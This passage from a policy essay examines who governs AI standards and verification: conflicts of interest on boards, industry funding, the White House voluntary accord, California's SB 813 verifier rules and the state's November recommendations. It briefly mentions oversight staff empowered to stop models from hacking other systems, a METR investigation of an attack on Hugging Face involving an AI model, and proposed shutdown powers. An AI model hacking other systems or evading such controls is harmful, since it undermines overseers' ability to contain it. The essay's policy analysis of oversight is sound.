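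Even one public governor drifting toward the industry can change the outcome of a vote. On a hypothetical board with 12 public governors, 10 from the industry and a chief executive, a majority is 12 votes. If the chief executive sides with the industry, they have 11 votes and need only one public governor. She might have joined as an independent professor and accepted a developer's research grant two years later, while still counting as one of the 12 public governors. A rule requiring governors to declare new interests every year would help, and so would letting an outside group ask for a governor's removal, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite meant by contestability.

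Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that people would trust a body that "measures only what companies and security agencies fear". They say the public's own concerns are jobs, privacy and inequality. Neither Hassabis's plan nor the reported plan for the Standards Authority covers any of these. The body would need a wider remit as well as wider membership, because a union official on the board would otherwise spend her meetings reviewing tests for malware and pathogens. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

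The proposed remedy is to separate three jobs from the start. People who define what counts as "safe" would take no money from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for testing tools that every evaluator could share. Evaluation would be separate from both. This would stop developers from funding the standards they have to meet, but someone else would have to pay, most obviously governments and foundations, which have their own priorities.

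### What the defenders can say

Speed is the best argument for an industry-led body, because a standard that arrives two years late may describe models that nobody uses any more. The Standards Authority's founders hoped to open it within months, while California has until January 2028 just to publish its criteria for people who verify AI. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every quarter, which few government agencies could manage through normal rule-making.

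The need for expertise is another reason to include people from industry, as Nguyen and colleagues accept, because many of the few qualified testers work for private companies. A board with no members from industry could easily miss a flaw that an engineer from a rival laboratory would notice immediately.

Testing is also expensive. Hassabis expects most of the money will have to come from the industry if the body is to hire the best researchers and pay for large-scale computing. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model was from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR could hardly have done the work as well without OpenAI's help, but it depended on the company it was investigating for both its budget and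 its main tool.

Industry funding is less of a problem if the companies can't withhold it. If three developers voluntarily split a standards body's budget equally and one leaves after a harsh report, the body loses a third of its funding. If Congress made the payments compulsory, that developer could stop paying only by giving up the American market. Nuclear power companies fund most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through compulsory fees. The defenders are therefore right that industry money is compatible with serious oversight, but under the Standards Authority proposal, as reported, no law would require developers to pay.

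### Six companies at the White House

On 29 September, five days after the Standards Authority became public, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson announced it with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes technology leaders crowded round a table and sums up the terms as telling them to press ahead, stay optimistic and police themselves. Axios and IAPP mention nobody there from a union, a consumer group, a civil-rights organisation or a safety nonprofit.

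Under the accord described by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company promises to monitor its own models' abilities and alignment, give its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, and let outsiders assess its controls. An independent committee of the company's own board would review reports on its progress. Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, but the terms Duball describes don't let one company inspect another, and no penalty applies to a company that breaks its word.

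Reactions differed over whether this was a sensible start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and changing the race between developers.

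The administration's AI task force now follows up on the accord. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, including an end-of-year deadline for hiring outside auditors (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies that met the task force as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. If each company picks its own auditor, the hiring deadline will add auditors without giving the public any say in who they are.

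### Who may verify a model under SB 813

California wrote private verifiers into law when Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop rules for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove a verifier, for example for a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse.

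*SB 813* (2026), as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires the agency to consider whether a verifier is free from the developer's control. It lets developers pay verifiers reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a harsh verifier, like a harsh embedded evaluator, could still lose the next contract. Verifiers must report changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature every year, which would at least help journalists see which verifiers depend on which developers.

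Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law after that. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that California's rules would conflict with national and international standards.

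Under SB 813, the agency must convene working groups on standards and criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil-society organisations appear only in a list of nine kinds of party that the agency should consult "as appropriate", so the agency could follow the law without involving a union.

Earlier drafts would have given private bodies much more public power. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have chosen private regulators to certify models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence when injured people sued. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Another draft proposed a state commission on AI standards. Legislators dropped all these ideas. Under the final law, a court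 can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive, so plaintiffs can still argue that the verifier missed something.

### California's November recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency published broader recommendations on 18 November, after an executive order from Governor Newsom. Four experts advised it: Jason Goldman, formerly of Google and Twitter; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies law and AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist. The agency also consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services. The governor's announcement names no union, consumer group or civil-rights organisation among those consulted and doesn't mention the residents who took part in Engaged California.

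The choice of experts probably influenced the result. In a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, Hadfield had argued for private regulators licensed by the state, and the recommendations rely heavily on verification organisations. Nelson had led work on a federal "AI Bill of Rights" that dealt with discrimination and privacy. But an adviser who understands discrimination cannot replace a civil-rights group with a seat, because the group could keep objecting after the report was finished.

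The recommendations would change the state's role more than SB 813 does. California would itself set minimum standards and require independent checks both during training and before release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Private verifiers would monitor the laboratories, and some would work inside them. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project welcomed the call for mandatory embedded evaluators. The governor's office chose the reactions in this collection, so it contains little criticism. It also includes support from Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

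The table compares what each plan says about choosing people and paying them.

| Plan | Who chooses | Groups with a place | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Not stated | Technical experts and open-source representatives | Mostly the industry |
| Standards Authority, as reported | The companies' working group | Undecided; names discussed include former officials, an investor and safety researchers | Not reported |
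| White House accord | Apparently each company | The companies and federal officials | Apparently each company |
| SB 813 | The state approves verifiers; a developer may hire one or none | Company engineers and safety experts, with others "as appropriate" | The developer may pay |
| California's recommendations | Left to the legislature | Verifiers that the state approves | Left to the legislature |

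Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who praised California's report, pointed out that it deliberately leaves open who pays verifiers and who selects them. These questions may come up soon, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will work with the legislature from January to put standards, independent verification and shutdown powers into law.

If legislators let each developer choose and pay its own verifier, they will repeat the weakness of the White House accord, even with state licensing. They could instead collect a fee from every large developer and have the agency assign the verifiers, ideally for fixed terms that a developer can't cut short. The same fee could also fund a few investigations a year on subjects that unions, consumer advocates and civil-rights groups choose.
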